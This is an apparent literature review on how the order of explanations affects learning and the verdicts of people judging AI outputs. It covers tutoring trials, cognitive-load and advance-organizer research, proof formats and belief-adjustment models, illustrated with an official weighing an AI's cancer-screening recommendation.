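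In the studies closest to ordering a prerequisite map, an algorithm chose among topics that depended on one another. None found a clear advantage over all the comparison sequences. Most covered basic school mathematics, which the students were presumably also learning in class, so a better sequence in the software had less room to help. Predicting what a student will learn next is also much harder when it depends on everything they have already studied. These results are discouraging for anyone who expects large gains from a clever order, but they don't show that a bad order is harmless, because most reasonable comparison sequences would already have put basic topics first.

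The overall success rate also makes the algorithms look more effective than they are. Of the studies that found a benefit, 71% tested the algorithm only against random sequences or other algorithms that had no record of working well, compared with 35% of the studies that found no benefit. Beating a random sequence shows that the choice of activity can matter, but a competent teacher might have done just as well. Success was also more common when students were new to the subject, when the algorithm used an established theory of learning, and when researchers had first tested it on several different simulations of students. In real classrooms, only three of 15 studies found a clear overall benefit.

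Results since 2019 are mixed. Riedmann and colleagues cite a trial in which reinforcement learning scheduled the activities of a linear algebra course and beat a schedule designed by experts. In their own five-week trial with 56 primary school pupils, their algorithm chose how a reading app responded to mistakes (with encouragement, a hint or the solution) rather than which exercise came next. Pupils improved about equally with the algorithm and with rules written by experts.

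#### Choosing problems for 770 students in Taipei

The largest recent trial is more encouraging. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. A randomly chosen half got practice problems that went from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

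Chung and colleagues decided against standard Bayesian knowledge tracing because it records only right and wrong answers. Students' first attempts at a program rarely work, often because of a typing error, so the method would have estimated that they never learned anything. Instead, they used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts each student had made and how productively the student had used the chatbot. From this, the algorithm estimated the student's starting level, speed of learning and highest achievable level. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result and set its first problem. It repeated the process after each problem.

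On a written exam without AI, the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Chung and colleagues say this could equal six to nine months of schooling, but their conversion assumes that a year of school adds only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. In raw marks, the gain was about 3.6 points over the other group's average of 32.

The main analysis leaves out 154 final-year students because delays meant the algorithm ran for only about half of their course. With them included, the effect falls to about 0.12 and is no longer statistically significant. There was a good reason to exclude them, but the result would be more secure if the effect had remained significant with them included.

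Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but it fits the earlier finding that sequencing helps most when the material is new.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalised problems spent longer on them and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain. The researchers did not assign effort at random, so they don't claim to have proved that it caused the gain. If it did, the algorithm worked mainly by keeping students at a level where they were willing to persevere.

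The two groups solved different problems, so the trial did not isolate the effect of order. Each module had 40 problems, of which students usually had to complete 15, and the algorithm set harder ones on average than the other group received. Every student took the ten modules in the same order. The trial therefore shows that adapting the difficulty of practice can help, but not that one order of topics is better than another. Laboratory studies can test that more directly by showing people identical material in different orders.

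### AI that teaches and AI that does the work

Language models can now also give the step-by-step help that older tutoring programs needed years of programming to provide. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of one such tutor with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the model drafted and revised it until they were happy to send it. Students who chatted with the supervised AI did at least as well on every measure of learning as those who chatted with human tutors. This is good evidence for AI help under expert supervision, but an overseer may have no expert available to check what the AI teaches.

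Evidence on unsupervised chatbots is broader but mostly short-term. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies in which ChatGPT helped students learn on average, though results varied widely. About 70% of the studies that measured learning lasted eight weeks or less. In the Taipei course, the chatbot had instructions not to give answers until students had made a substantial effort.

Most AI assistants at work have no such instructions. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people learn something new while an AI is available to do the job for them in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years of experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions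 to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz, an effect size of 0.74, and did not finish significantly faster. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, chosen partly because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

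The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
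| Left the coding to it | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The AI group had only 26 people, about four per pattern, and they chose how to use the assistant. The most motivated may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Still, the scores suggest that the damage comes less from having an AI available than from people using it in place of their own thinking.

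The top row is the most relevant to oversight, because an overseer also starts with finished work and then has to understand it. The official could ask the AI why the 80% is not the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, then work out the right figure and compare it with the AI's. Asking only whether the AI's recommendation is sound would probably be quicker, but the official would learn little and have no independent reason to trust the answer.

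### An hour to learn and one output to judge

An overseer with only an hour can still learn from a tutoring program, but the results of short sessions vary widely. In the evaluations that Kulik and Fletcher reviewed, a one-hour lesson in the logic problems of an American law school admission test raised 30 college students' scores by 0.78 standard deviations. A lesson of about 80 minutes in engineering mechanics had an effect of 1.17 among 33 students in Singapore. But in two other studies, computer literacy lessons of 45 to 55 minutes had effects of only about 0.2, and students who spent 90 minutes learning to edit pictures did worse with the tutor than without it (−0.34).

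Adults can learn from tutoring programs. The average effect was 0.75 for learners past secondary school, compared with 0.44 for school pupils. The two largest effects in the review, 1.97 and 3.18, came from studies of US Navy trainees who learned to run computer systems with a program called the Digital Tutor. However, the training lasted eight weeks in one study and 16 in the other, and the two studies had only 64 participants in total. Fletcher, one of the two reviewers, also led both studies.

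It is unclear whether an overseer should expect a result closer to the 0.73 from locally written tests or the 0.13 from standardized ones. Lessons about one AI output can cover exactly the ideas it uses, so understanding that output may be like taking a local test. But the overseer also has to notice errors that the lessons didn't cover, and the lower figure may be a better guide to how well they will do that.

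Some of the methods would be hard to use for a single output. Bayesian knowledge tracing needs records of earlier learners to set its four parameters, and the Taipei algorithm relied on a pilot study. Correct verdicts can also be lucky guesses, so if the official in the earlier example could only approve or reject, it would take five correct verdicts in a row to pass 95%, instead of three correct answers. The official has only one recommendation to judge, so the extra cases would have to be invented or taken from past decisions.

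A sequencing algorithm also has less to do, because the official's map allows only three orders and any competent teacher would find one of them. A tutor could save more of the official's hour by finding out which items the official already knows. If each item took 12 minutes to teach, skipping two familiar ones would free 24 minutes for practising on flawed recommendations, including some with flaws the lessons had not mentioned.

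## Experiments on the order of explanation for learners

An order effect is a change in comprehension or judgement caused only by the order in which people see the same material. Psychologists have tested for order effects by giving groups of learners the same text or lesson in different sequences, which few tutoring trials do. In some of these experiments learners did better when the explanation came first, and in others when it came last, depending largely on what they already knew.

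### Context before or after a passage

In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played a tape of a short passage to five groups of ten people. Psychology Rocks' *Washing clothes* (2018) reproduces the passage, which includes the line "If the balloons popped, the sound wouldn't be able to carry". Each sentence is ordinary English, but few people can tell what the passage is about. It becomes clear with a picture that shows a man in the street serenading a woman in a high window, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up beside her.

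Nailib's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension* describes the five conditions. Afterwards everyone wrote down what they could remember, out of 14 ideas.

| What the group saw and heard | Ideas recalled |
|---|---|
| Passage once, no picture | 3.6 |
| Passage twice, no picture | 3.8 |
| Passage, then picture | 3.6 |
| Picture of the same objects rearranged, then passage | 4.0 |
| Picture, then passage | 8.0 |

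Seeing the picture first more than doubled recall, while seeing it afterwards made no difference. The rearranged picture hardly helped either. It showed the man, the balloons and the loudspeaker, but not how they worked together, so knowing which objects would come up was not enough.

Bransford and Johnson repeated the test with a vague description of washing clothes, according to InThinking. Among the 52 participants, those who heard the topic first recalled 5.8 of 18 ideas on average, compared with 2.7 for those who heard it afterwards and 2.8 for those who never heard it.

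These effects are large, but Bransford and Johnson wrote the passages to be obscure, and listeners couldn't replay the tape. The listeners also already knew about serenades and laundry, so the picture and the topic only had to show them which knowledge to use. The heading "conditional probability" would be much less helpful to an official who has never encountered the idea.

Reading an explanation first can also narrow what people take in. Mishra and Brewer (2003) had participants read a scientific theory and then a passage of data. People who read an explanatory theory remembered more of the data relevant to it than a comparison group did, but less of the irrelevant data. An official who reads the AI's argument first might likewise remember the survival figures it relies on and forget a figure it doesn't use, such as the number of women treated unnecessarily.

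### Teaching the parts before the whole

Order is usually thought to matter because working memory, which holds the information a person is using at a given moment, has limited capacity. According to *Cognitive Load Theory and Complex Learning*, working memory can store about seven new elements but normally works on only two to four, and it loses almost all of them within about 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. These limits apply only to new information. Working memory has no known limit for material a person has already learned, because long-term memory stores it in organised chunks.

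Some material puts little strain on working memory, however much of it there is. A learner can memorise a list of foreign words one at a time, but has to consider several words together to understand the grammar of a sentence. Conditional probability is more like grammar, because to work out what a positive screening result means, the official must combine three percentages, keep two groups of women apart and remember which group each percentage describes. None of these tasks is hard alone. Someone who already thinks easily in proportions can treat "80 of the 100 women with cancer" as a single fact, which leaves more working memory for the rest.

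If this account is right, teaching the parts first should help most when the parts are new and the learner has to combine many of them. The psychologist Richard Mayer calls this pre-training. He, Amanda Mathias and Karel Wetzell showed students a short narrated animation of how a car's brakes work, after first teaching some of them the name of each part and the ways it could move. *Pre-training Principle* (Mayer, 2012) reports five comparisons on brakes, tyre pumps and a geology game. In all five, students with pre-training did better on questions that required them to apply the explanation, with a median effect size of 0.85.

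The reported gains from pre-training are probably too optimistic a guide to the effect of order. Pre-training adds time and material unless the comparison group gets the same material later, so part of the gain may come from extra teaching. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* pooled 591 effects from 181 of his studies and found an average effect of 0.37 across all his design principles. Pre-training is not among the ten principles it highlights as having medium or large effects.

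There is also some doubt about how pre-training works. Learning the parts first should mainly reduce novices' intrinsic load, the mental effort that the material itself demands. But in *Rethinking pre-training* (2025), it did not significantly reduce intrinsic load for learners with less prior knowledge. Regardless of learners' prior knowledge, it did reduce extraneous load, the effort that comes from how the material is presented.

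Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002) controlled better for the amount of teaching. They taught industrial trainees in two rounds how to test electrical appliances for safety. One group first studied the steps without the explanation of how they fitted together, then studied the full explanation in the second round. The other group studied the full explanation in both rounds. Novices who started with the isolated steps did better on questions that required understanding, even though they had seen the full explanation only once. Trainees who already knew more about the subject did not benefit.

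This is good evidence that a complete explanation can fail to help someone who isn't ready for it. It also suggests that the official could benefit from learning a procedure before its justification, for example by counting the true and false positives among 10,000 women before studying why the 80% and the 7.8% differ. But if the lesson ended there, the official might be able to repeat the calculation without being able to tell when it applies.

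A writer doesn't have to put every prerequisite at the beginning. In *An Investigation of Lookbacks During Studying*, people read 24 pages and answered questions along the way. When later material depended on something they had not fully understood, about half of them had to go back and reread it. Those who reread understood the later material better than the others. This comes close to testing a prerequisite map, since they returned to a known gap just when it mattered. But they also spent longer on the prerequisites, so the gain may not come from the timing alone.

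### Starting with an overview

In 1960 the psychologist David Ausubel proposed starting a lesson with an "advance organizer", a short introduction that is more general than the lesson and gives learners a framework for the details. Before his students read a long passage about the properties of steel, one group read about how metals and alloys differ in general, and the other read about the history of steelmaking. The group that read about metals and alloys did better by roughly half a standard deviation, according to Matuschak's *Ausubel*.

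Later reviews confirm that organizers help on average, but their estimates of the effect vary. Luiten, Ames and Ackerson (1980) combined 135 studies and found an average effect of 0.21 on learning, while Stone (1983) found 0.66. TCEA's *Advance organizers for deeper learning* quotes a figure of 0.41 from the education researcher John Hattie, who combines the results of other meta-analyses. The estimates may vary partly because researchers have applied the term "advance organizer" to summaries, diagrams, analogies and lists of questions. Bryce and Blown (2023), in *Ausubel’s meaningful learning re-visited*, argue that later work on cognition and neuroscience challenges the theory behind advance organizers.

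According to a 1986 review by Bell-Gradler, cited by Montgomery College, organizers work best when learners find the material unfamiliar or disorganised, when they know little about related subjects, and when they are tested on applying what they learned to something new. All three conditions hold for the official. But an organizer has to use terms the learner already understands, and the AI's summary of its case may not.

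The benefit of an overview also depends on who writes it. Ponce, Mayer and Méndez (2023) reviewed experiments on outlining, which Matuschak also summarises. Learners who wrote an outline while reading scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on comprehension than those who did not. Outlines supplied by the teacher helped memory as much as the learners' own, but helped comprehension only about half as much. An official might therefore understand more by listing the steps of the AI's argument than by reading a list the AI supplies, though this would take some extra time.

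### Proofs from the top down

Mathematical proofs are a useful test case because their logical dependencies are explicit. In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron suggested writing proofs in levels. The top level gives the main idea, the next shows how to carry it out, and lower levels fill in the details. Passages between the levels can explain why the proof is structured as it is.

One of Leron's examples is the theorem that there are infinitely many "triadic" primes, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. The ordinary linear proof runs as follows.

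1. Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 always have a product that does so too. For example, 5 × 9 = 45, which is 4 × 11 + 1.
2. Suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes. Leave out 3, multiply the others together, multiply the result by 4 and add 3. Call this number M.
3. No triadic prime divides M, and neither does 2. All of M's prime factors must therefore leave a remainder of 1.
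4. By step 1, M itself must leave a remainder of 1. But M leaves a remainder of 3, which is a contradiction.

If 3, 7 and 11 were the only triadic primes, M would be 4 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 311, which is a triadic prime missing from the list. A reader of the linear proof doesn't find out what step 1 is for until step 4. Leron's version begins with the plan to build a number that must have a triadic prime factor but isn't divisible by any prime on the list. It then explains the choice of M and leaves the fact in step 1 until last.

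Mathematics educators recommended this format for decades, and some wrote as if research had established that it worked. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) knew of no study that had shown this, so they tested the format in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*. They recruited 300 advanced mathematics students from 50 leading American departments and randomly assigned them to read a linear or a structured proof. Some students read the triadic primes proof, whose method was unfamiliar to most of them. Others read a proof that used routine calculus to show that an equation's only solution is zero. The students then answered questions without looking back at the proof.

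| Question | Routine proof: linear | Routine proof: structured | Unfamiliar proof: linear | Unfamiliar proof: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a good summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the idea to a new problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Explain how a claim is justified | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant. The structured version helped students recognise a summary of the routine proof, but made them worse at applying the unfamiliar proof to an example. The first result is weak evidence of better understanding, because readers of the structured proof had just read a summary and so had an advantage in recognising one. The study also compared nine questions, which gives a roughly one in three chance of at least one "significant" difference through luck.

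The students' own ratings were similar across groups and would not have revealed any of this. Between 72% and 75% of each group said they fully understood the routine proof, and between 48% and 52% said so of the unfamiliar one.

Fuller and colleagues also interviewed 18 students, of whom 14 complained that structured proofs jumped around. By the time they reached the details of a claim, they had forgotten the claim. One student understood the top level of the triadic primes proof only after reading the level below. Another found the calculus proof easy to follow despite the format, because they had seen many like it in an analysis course. The researchers suggest that a summary gives readers a framework only if those readers already know the methods it mentions. For new and difficult methods, they recommend presenting the proof in linear order and summarising it afterwards.

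Other attempts to make a proof's structure visible have had mixed results. Lara Alcock designed "e-proofs", which highlight the logical connections on screen. Students who read an e-proof did no better than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than students who saw it in a lecture.

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting readers choose their own path through a proof. Its system links a written proof to a version in Lean, a proof assistant. Readers can click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it. They can also enter their own numbers and see where the proof fails if those numbers violate an assumption. In a study with 16 participants, people using the system gave more correct and more detailed answers to comprehension questions than people given the proof and a chatbot.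 The sample is small, and the worked examples may have helped more than the links. Still, links are one way to reduce jumping about, because readers go back to an earlier step only when they need it.

### Trying the problem before hearing the explanation

Pre-training, organizers and summaries all help learners before the difficult part. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, proposes helping them afterwards. In "productive failure", students attempt a problem that they don't yet have the concepts to solve, and a teacher then uses their attempts to explain the right method. In one of Kapur's tasks, students had to decide which of several footballers scored most consistently from year to year. They tried various measures of their own before a teacher introduced the standard deviation.

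Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. *Productive Failure* (2023) summarises its main findings. The 166 comparisons were between problem-solving followed by instruction and the reverse order. Students who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of concepts and transfer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51), but no differently on tests of procedures (−0.03). In Tech & Learning's *Study*, Sinha gives computing a standard deviation as an example of something students learn equally well in either order. Trying the problem first seems to work better for understanding why the steps make sense or applying the idea elsewhere.

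Only 81 of the comparisons test order alone, with random assignment and the same two activities in opposite sequence. The others took place in classrooms where the groups also differed in other ways, such as having different teachers. The 81 comparisons showed a somewhat smaller benefit, though the difference could be due to chance. Sinha and Kapur also estimate a "true" effect of 0.87 after allowing for publication bias. This estimate is hard to accept because correcting for unpublished failures normally shrinks an effect, and their method uses only statistically significant results. The figure of 0.36 is safer, though it also comes from a search limited to papers that cited Kapur's own work.

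Productive failure did not help everyone. Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they knew too little to make a useful attempt. Instruction first also worked slightly better for general skills, such as changing only one variable at a time in an experiment, possibly because beginners get no sign that their attempt has failed. This exception matters for oversight because many of the skills it requires are general. For example, an official who accepts five-year survival as proof that screening saves lives won't notice the mistake and so can't learn from it.

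The benefit may depend on what the first activity draws attention to. In the main experiment of *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998), psychology students either looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments or summarised a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard the same lecture. The students who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. Students who worked with the data twice and heard no lecture did poorly, so the explanation was still needed.

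An easier way to get learners thinking first is to ask them a question or two. *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) reports that answering test questions before a lesson improves learning, but that studies conflict over whether this extends to material the questions didn't cover. Asking the official in advance what the 80% is a percentage of would probably help them understand that point, but it might not help them with the survival argument further down the page.

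### Help that gets in the way

Support that helps novices can be useless or even harmful to people who know the subject. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews about a decade of research on it. The explanation again relies on working memory. Experts already have an organised picture of the subject, and if they also have to read a beginner's explanation, they spend effort matching it to what they know. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* concludes that experts may learn more with less support.

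The best order can also depend on how much the learner already knows. Reisslein and colleagues (2006) taught students to analyse electrical circuits using worked examples and practice problems. On average, it made no difference whether the example or the problem came first. But students who knew little did best when the example came first, while those who knew more did best when the problem came first.

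Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) found something similar when they varied a text's coherence, meaning how fully it states the connections between ideas. A coherent text might read "The study was small, so the test may miss more cancers than it appears to", while a less coherent one would give the two facts without connecting them. School students read different versions of a text about heart disease. Those who knew little about the subject learned more from the coherent version. Those who knew more did better on inference and problem-solving questions after reading the less coherent version, but they did not remember the text better. McNamara and colleagues think the gaps made knowledgeable readers work out the connections themselves.

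This finding is a poor reason to write badly. In a later experiment, Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) found that only knowledgeable students with weaker reading skills benefited from gaps in the text. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the coherent text, presumably because they were already thinking actively about what they read. McNamara's texts differed in wording as well as arrangement, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about order.

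### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether learners could use what came first. Bransford and Johnson's listeners could use the picture because they understood serenades. Fuller's students could use a summary of a calculus proof but often couldn't use a summary of an unfamiliar proof. Secondary school students could make a reasonable attempt at measuring consistency, whereas younger children given a hard problem may just have been lost. Learners need enough knowledge to get started when the whole comes before the parts, or the problem before the explanation.

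Learners may need a fairly definite minimum of background knowledge to understand a text. O'Reilly and colleagues found a threshold below which students will probably struggle, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*. However, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) analysed 8,776 effect sizes in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* and found that prior knowledge strongly predicts how much people know after a lesson but hardly predicts how much they gain from it. Novices can catch up on a particular point if the lesson suits them.

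Harder material leaves less room in working memory, and trying a problem first uses some of that room. Sinha and Kapur acknowledge recent evidence that the advantage of trying first may shrink as the material becomes more complex, which is also when Pollock's isolated steps should help most. A learner can combine the two approaches by studying the difficult parts separately and then trying to put them together before seeing how an expert does it.

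Finally, the choice of test can hide an order effect or create one. Productive failure appears to help on tests of transfer but not on tests of calculation. Leron's proofs look good when readers have to recognise a summary, but bad when they have to work through an example. The most relevant tests for overseers involve applying an idea to a new case, since an error in an AI's output rarely looks like the example in the lesson. Even in these tests, learners know that there is a problem to solve. None of the experiments here required people to find a mistake in the explanation itself.

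### Two orders for the screening recommendation

Suppose the health authority can rearrange the AI's page of reasons for each reader. For an official with no training in statistics, the page should begin with a sentence or two in everyday language explaining that the AI recommends offering the test to every woman of a certain age, and that the official has to decide whether the benefits would justify the false alarms and unnecessary treatment. This is safer than opening with the AI's own summary, which would mention conditional probabilities and confidence intervals before the official knew what they were.

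The lessons come next, starting with proportions. The official's map allows three orders, one of which puts conditional probability between sampling variation and confidence intervals. The complaints about structured proofs are a reason to avoid that order, because the official would have to keep sampling variation in mind through an unrelated lesson. The other two orders put confidence intervals right after sampling variation. No experiment has compared the three orders, and the difference is probably small.

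Once the official is comfortable with proportions, they could estimate how many of 1,030 women who test positive have cancer before reading an explanation of conditional probability. Many people would say about 80%, then learn that only 80 of the women do. The survival argument needs a different order because a wrong answer there feels right. The page should first explain how earlier diagnosis can lengthen survival after diagnosis without delaying death, then give the official a new case to judge, and only then present the AI's full argument.

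An epidemiologist would find most of this distracting. Her page could open with the question, the raw figures and a description of the studies, and show the AI's reasons only after she has reached a provisional view. Basic terms could link to their explanations. She would then have to make the connections herself, as McNamara's more knowledgeable readers did, and would be less likely to overlook figures that the AI leaves out of its argument.

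Asking readers two or three short questions at the start, one for each main idea, would be a better way to decide who gets which page than relying on job title alone. Pollock's and Reisslein's results depended on what people knew about the particular subject, and three quarters of the American physicians surveyed misread five-year survival despite their medical training. A radiologist might need the expert's page for the accuracy of the scans and the novice's page for the survival figures.

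## Experiments on the order of explanation for people judging AI

An overseer reads an AI's explanation to reach a verdict. A better order may improve the verdict by helping the overseer understand the explanation. But order can also change the verdict without changing what the overseer understands, for example by making the last argument the most persuasive. Few experiments with AI explanations have measured both effects.

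### Six sentences in four orders

Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, did measure both. They tested whether people understand a recommendation better when its reasons are ordered by what they tend to emphasise themselves. First, 122 volunteers read about four services, such as a mobile phone plan and a home-cleaning service, and wrote down how they interpreted each one. Every description gave six kinds of information: price, travel, what the service includes, what the experience is like, availability and conditions of use. Software estimated how prominent each kind was in a person's texts and put the most prominent first. It then placed the two kinds that the person most often mentioned together next to each other, which changed the order for 28 of the 122 people.

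In a later session, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with six short sentences, one for each kind of information, and only their order varied. Every participant saw one recommendation in each of four orders: their own, another participant's, one based on everyone else's average, and one chosen by a small language model that had the person's profile and the sentences. The pairing of recommendations with orders was random for each participant.

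The sentences then disappeared, and participants said whether they would accept the recommendation. Next, they answered one question about a single fact and another that required combining at least two facts.

| Order of the sentences | All answers correct | Single fact | Combining facts | Felt they understood | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
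| Another participant's | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Everyone else's average | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model's | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

Readers understood significantly more with their own order than with any of the others. The size of the gain is surprising, because people read at their own pace, spent about 40 seconds on each explanation and could easily have reread six short sentences. The average order also did no better than a stranger's, which is odd. Participants answered from memory, so their own order may have helped them remember the facts more than understand them. The study had only eight questions, and for the concert the language model's order did slightly better than the reader's own (78.3% against 73.4%). Another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

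None of the six sentences built on another. A reader can understand when a film starts without knowing what the ticket costs, so all 720 possible orders made sense. The study therefore tests personal order and gives no evidence about prerequisite order. The two could be combined by using a profile of the official to help choose among the three orders that the prerequisite map allows. But the profile would not justify explaining confidence intervals before sampling variation, no matter how often the official mentions confidence intervals.

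Order had no reliable overall effect on acceptance. With 122 answers for each order, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Going to a concert is a matter of taste, so the acceptance figures can't show whether anyone judged better. Munduku and Negre cite earlier work by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations left people more satisfied but made their decisions less effective.

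### When the AI's mistakes come early

When an overseer judges many outputs, the first few may affect how much they trust the AI. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment on this by Nourani and colleagues (2021). People who saw the AI succeed early formed a more accurate picture of how it worked, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves. People who saw it fail early underestimated it. Overseers who understand an AI better therefore won't necessarily judge its outputs better.

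Pesenti and colleagues doubted that the result would hold when people can correct the AI. They showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs of faces, each with a box where an AI had supposedly found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The AI was fictitious, and its boxes were right 60% of the time overall in every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third group.

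The order made almost no difference to how well people placed the boxes. On average, their boxes covered 76% of the true area when the AI improved, 76% when it got worse and 75% when it stayed the same. Order had a clear effect only on difficult images where the AI was wrong. On these, participants' boxes overlapped the AI's by 19% if most of its errors had come early, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early failures seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the AI, although all three groups rated its trustworthiness about the same.

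In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that developers had updated the AI in between. The second session was identical for everyone, and people did equally well in it (78%) whether the AI had been good or bad in the first. They may have reset their expectations after the update.

The task may explain why these effects were so much smaller than those Nourani and colleagues found. Anyone can look for a face, so participants could judge every image themselves and needed little trust in the AI. An official who can't check the AI's statistics has less independent evidence, so a run of good early recommendations may influence them more.

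### When two explanations disagree

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the order of the explanations instead of the order of the cases in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*. In their second study, 231 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 or politics were true. A language model had written two explanations for each claim, one analysing the wording, such as emotional language, and the other discussing the speaker's position and record. Some participants saw the wording explanation first, and others saw the speaker explanation first. The two explanations agreed on some claims and contradicted each other on others.

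The order of the two explanations had no reliable effect on how often people were right, but whether the explanations agreed mattered far more. For COVID-19 claims, people were right about 70% of the time when the explanations agreed and about a third of the time when they didn't. People who saw no explanation were right 48% of the time.

Order affected a score that counted confidence as well as accuracy, but only when the topic was COVID-19. When the explanation about the speaker came first, people scored 69 out of 100 if the next explanation agreed with it and 18 if it didn't. When the explanation about wording came first, the corresponding scores were 37 and 29. Since accuracy hardly depended on order, the difference probably comes from how sure people were. The effect appeared for only one of two topics and on one of two measures, so it may not be general.

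### How the same facts can lead to opposite verdicts

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, in which order can change a verdict even if the reader understands every fact equally well. In this model, people start from an initial belief, called an anchor, and adjust it as evidence arrives (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020, *The cost of asking*). The model also assumes that the same piece of contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and that favourable evidence can raise a weak belief more than a strong one (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*).

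In a simple version of the model, a belief b lies between 0 (certainly reject) and 1 (certainly approve), and each piece of evidence has a strength s.

- Favourable evidence closes a share s of the gap to 1, so the new belief is b + s(1 − b).
- Unfavourable evidence removes a share s of the current belief, so the new belief is b − sb.

Suppose the official starts at 0.5 and reads two facts about the screening test, each with a strength of 0.5. The favourable fact is that the test finds 80% of cancers, and the unfavourable one is that about 92% of positive results are false alarms.

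| Order | Start | After one fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable first | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Favourable last | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |

An official who approves anything above 0.5 would reject the test after seeing the facts in one order and approve it after seeing them in the other, even if they could answer every question about both facts correctly each time. Under the rules of probability, equally strong evidence for and against would cancel out. For example, evidence that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, and equally strong evidence against it divides them by three, returning the belief to 0.5.

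The gap between the two orders is the product of the two strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the starting belief. Two facts with strengths of 0.1 would produce a gap of only 0.01, and two facts on the same side would produce none. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found that the latest evidence counted for more when the evidence was mixed, especially when the items were far apart in value. The effect remained after training designed to help people understand the task, so better comprehension may not remove it.

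The latest evidence counts for more when people update their belief after each item. If they give only one verdict at the end, the earliest evidence can count for more, according to Hogarth and Einhorn. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) fits this. Participants read background information and made a single estimate, having seen a suggested answer either before or after the background. The study's index is 0 when the estimate equals the suggested answer and 1 when the estimate is as far from the suggestion as the true answer is. The average was 0.51 when the suggestion came first and 0.68 when it came last, so the early suggestion influenced estimates more. An official reading a page of reasons may form a view along the way or wait until the end, so it is hard to predict which position on the page is the most persuasive.

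Alternating the evidence should help in either case. Suppose three facts are favourable and three are unfavourable, each with strength 0.2. In the step-by-step model, the official ends at 0.38 if all the favourable facts come first and at 0.62 if they all come last. If the two kinds alternate, the official ends at 0.46 or 0.54, depending on which kind comes first. The page can alternate the evidence and still teach the underlying ideas in prerequisite order.

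### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If early information has so much influence, overseers might do better to form their own view before they see the AI's. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product three times, first after reading its description, then after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and finally after reading whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

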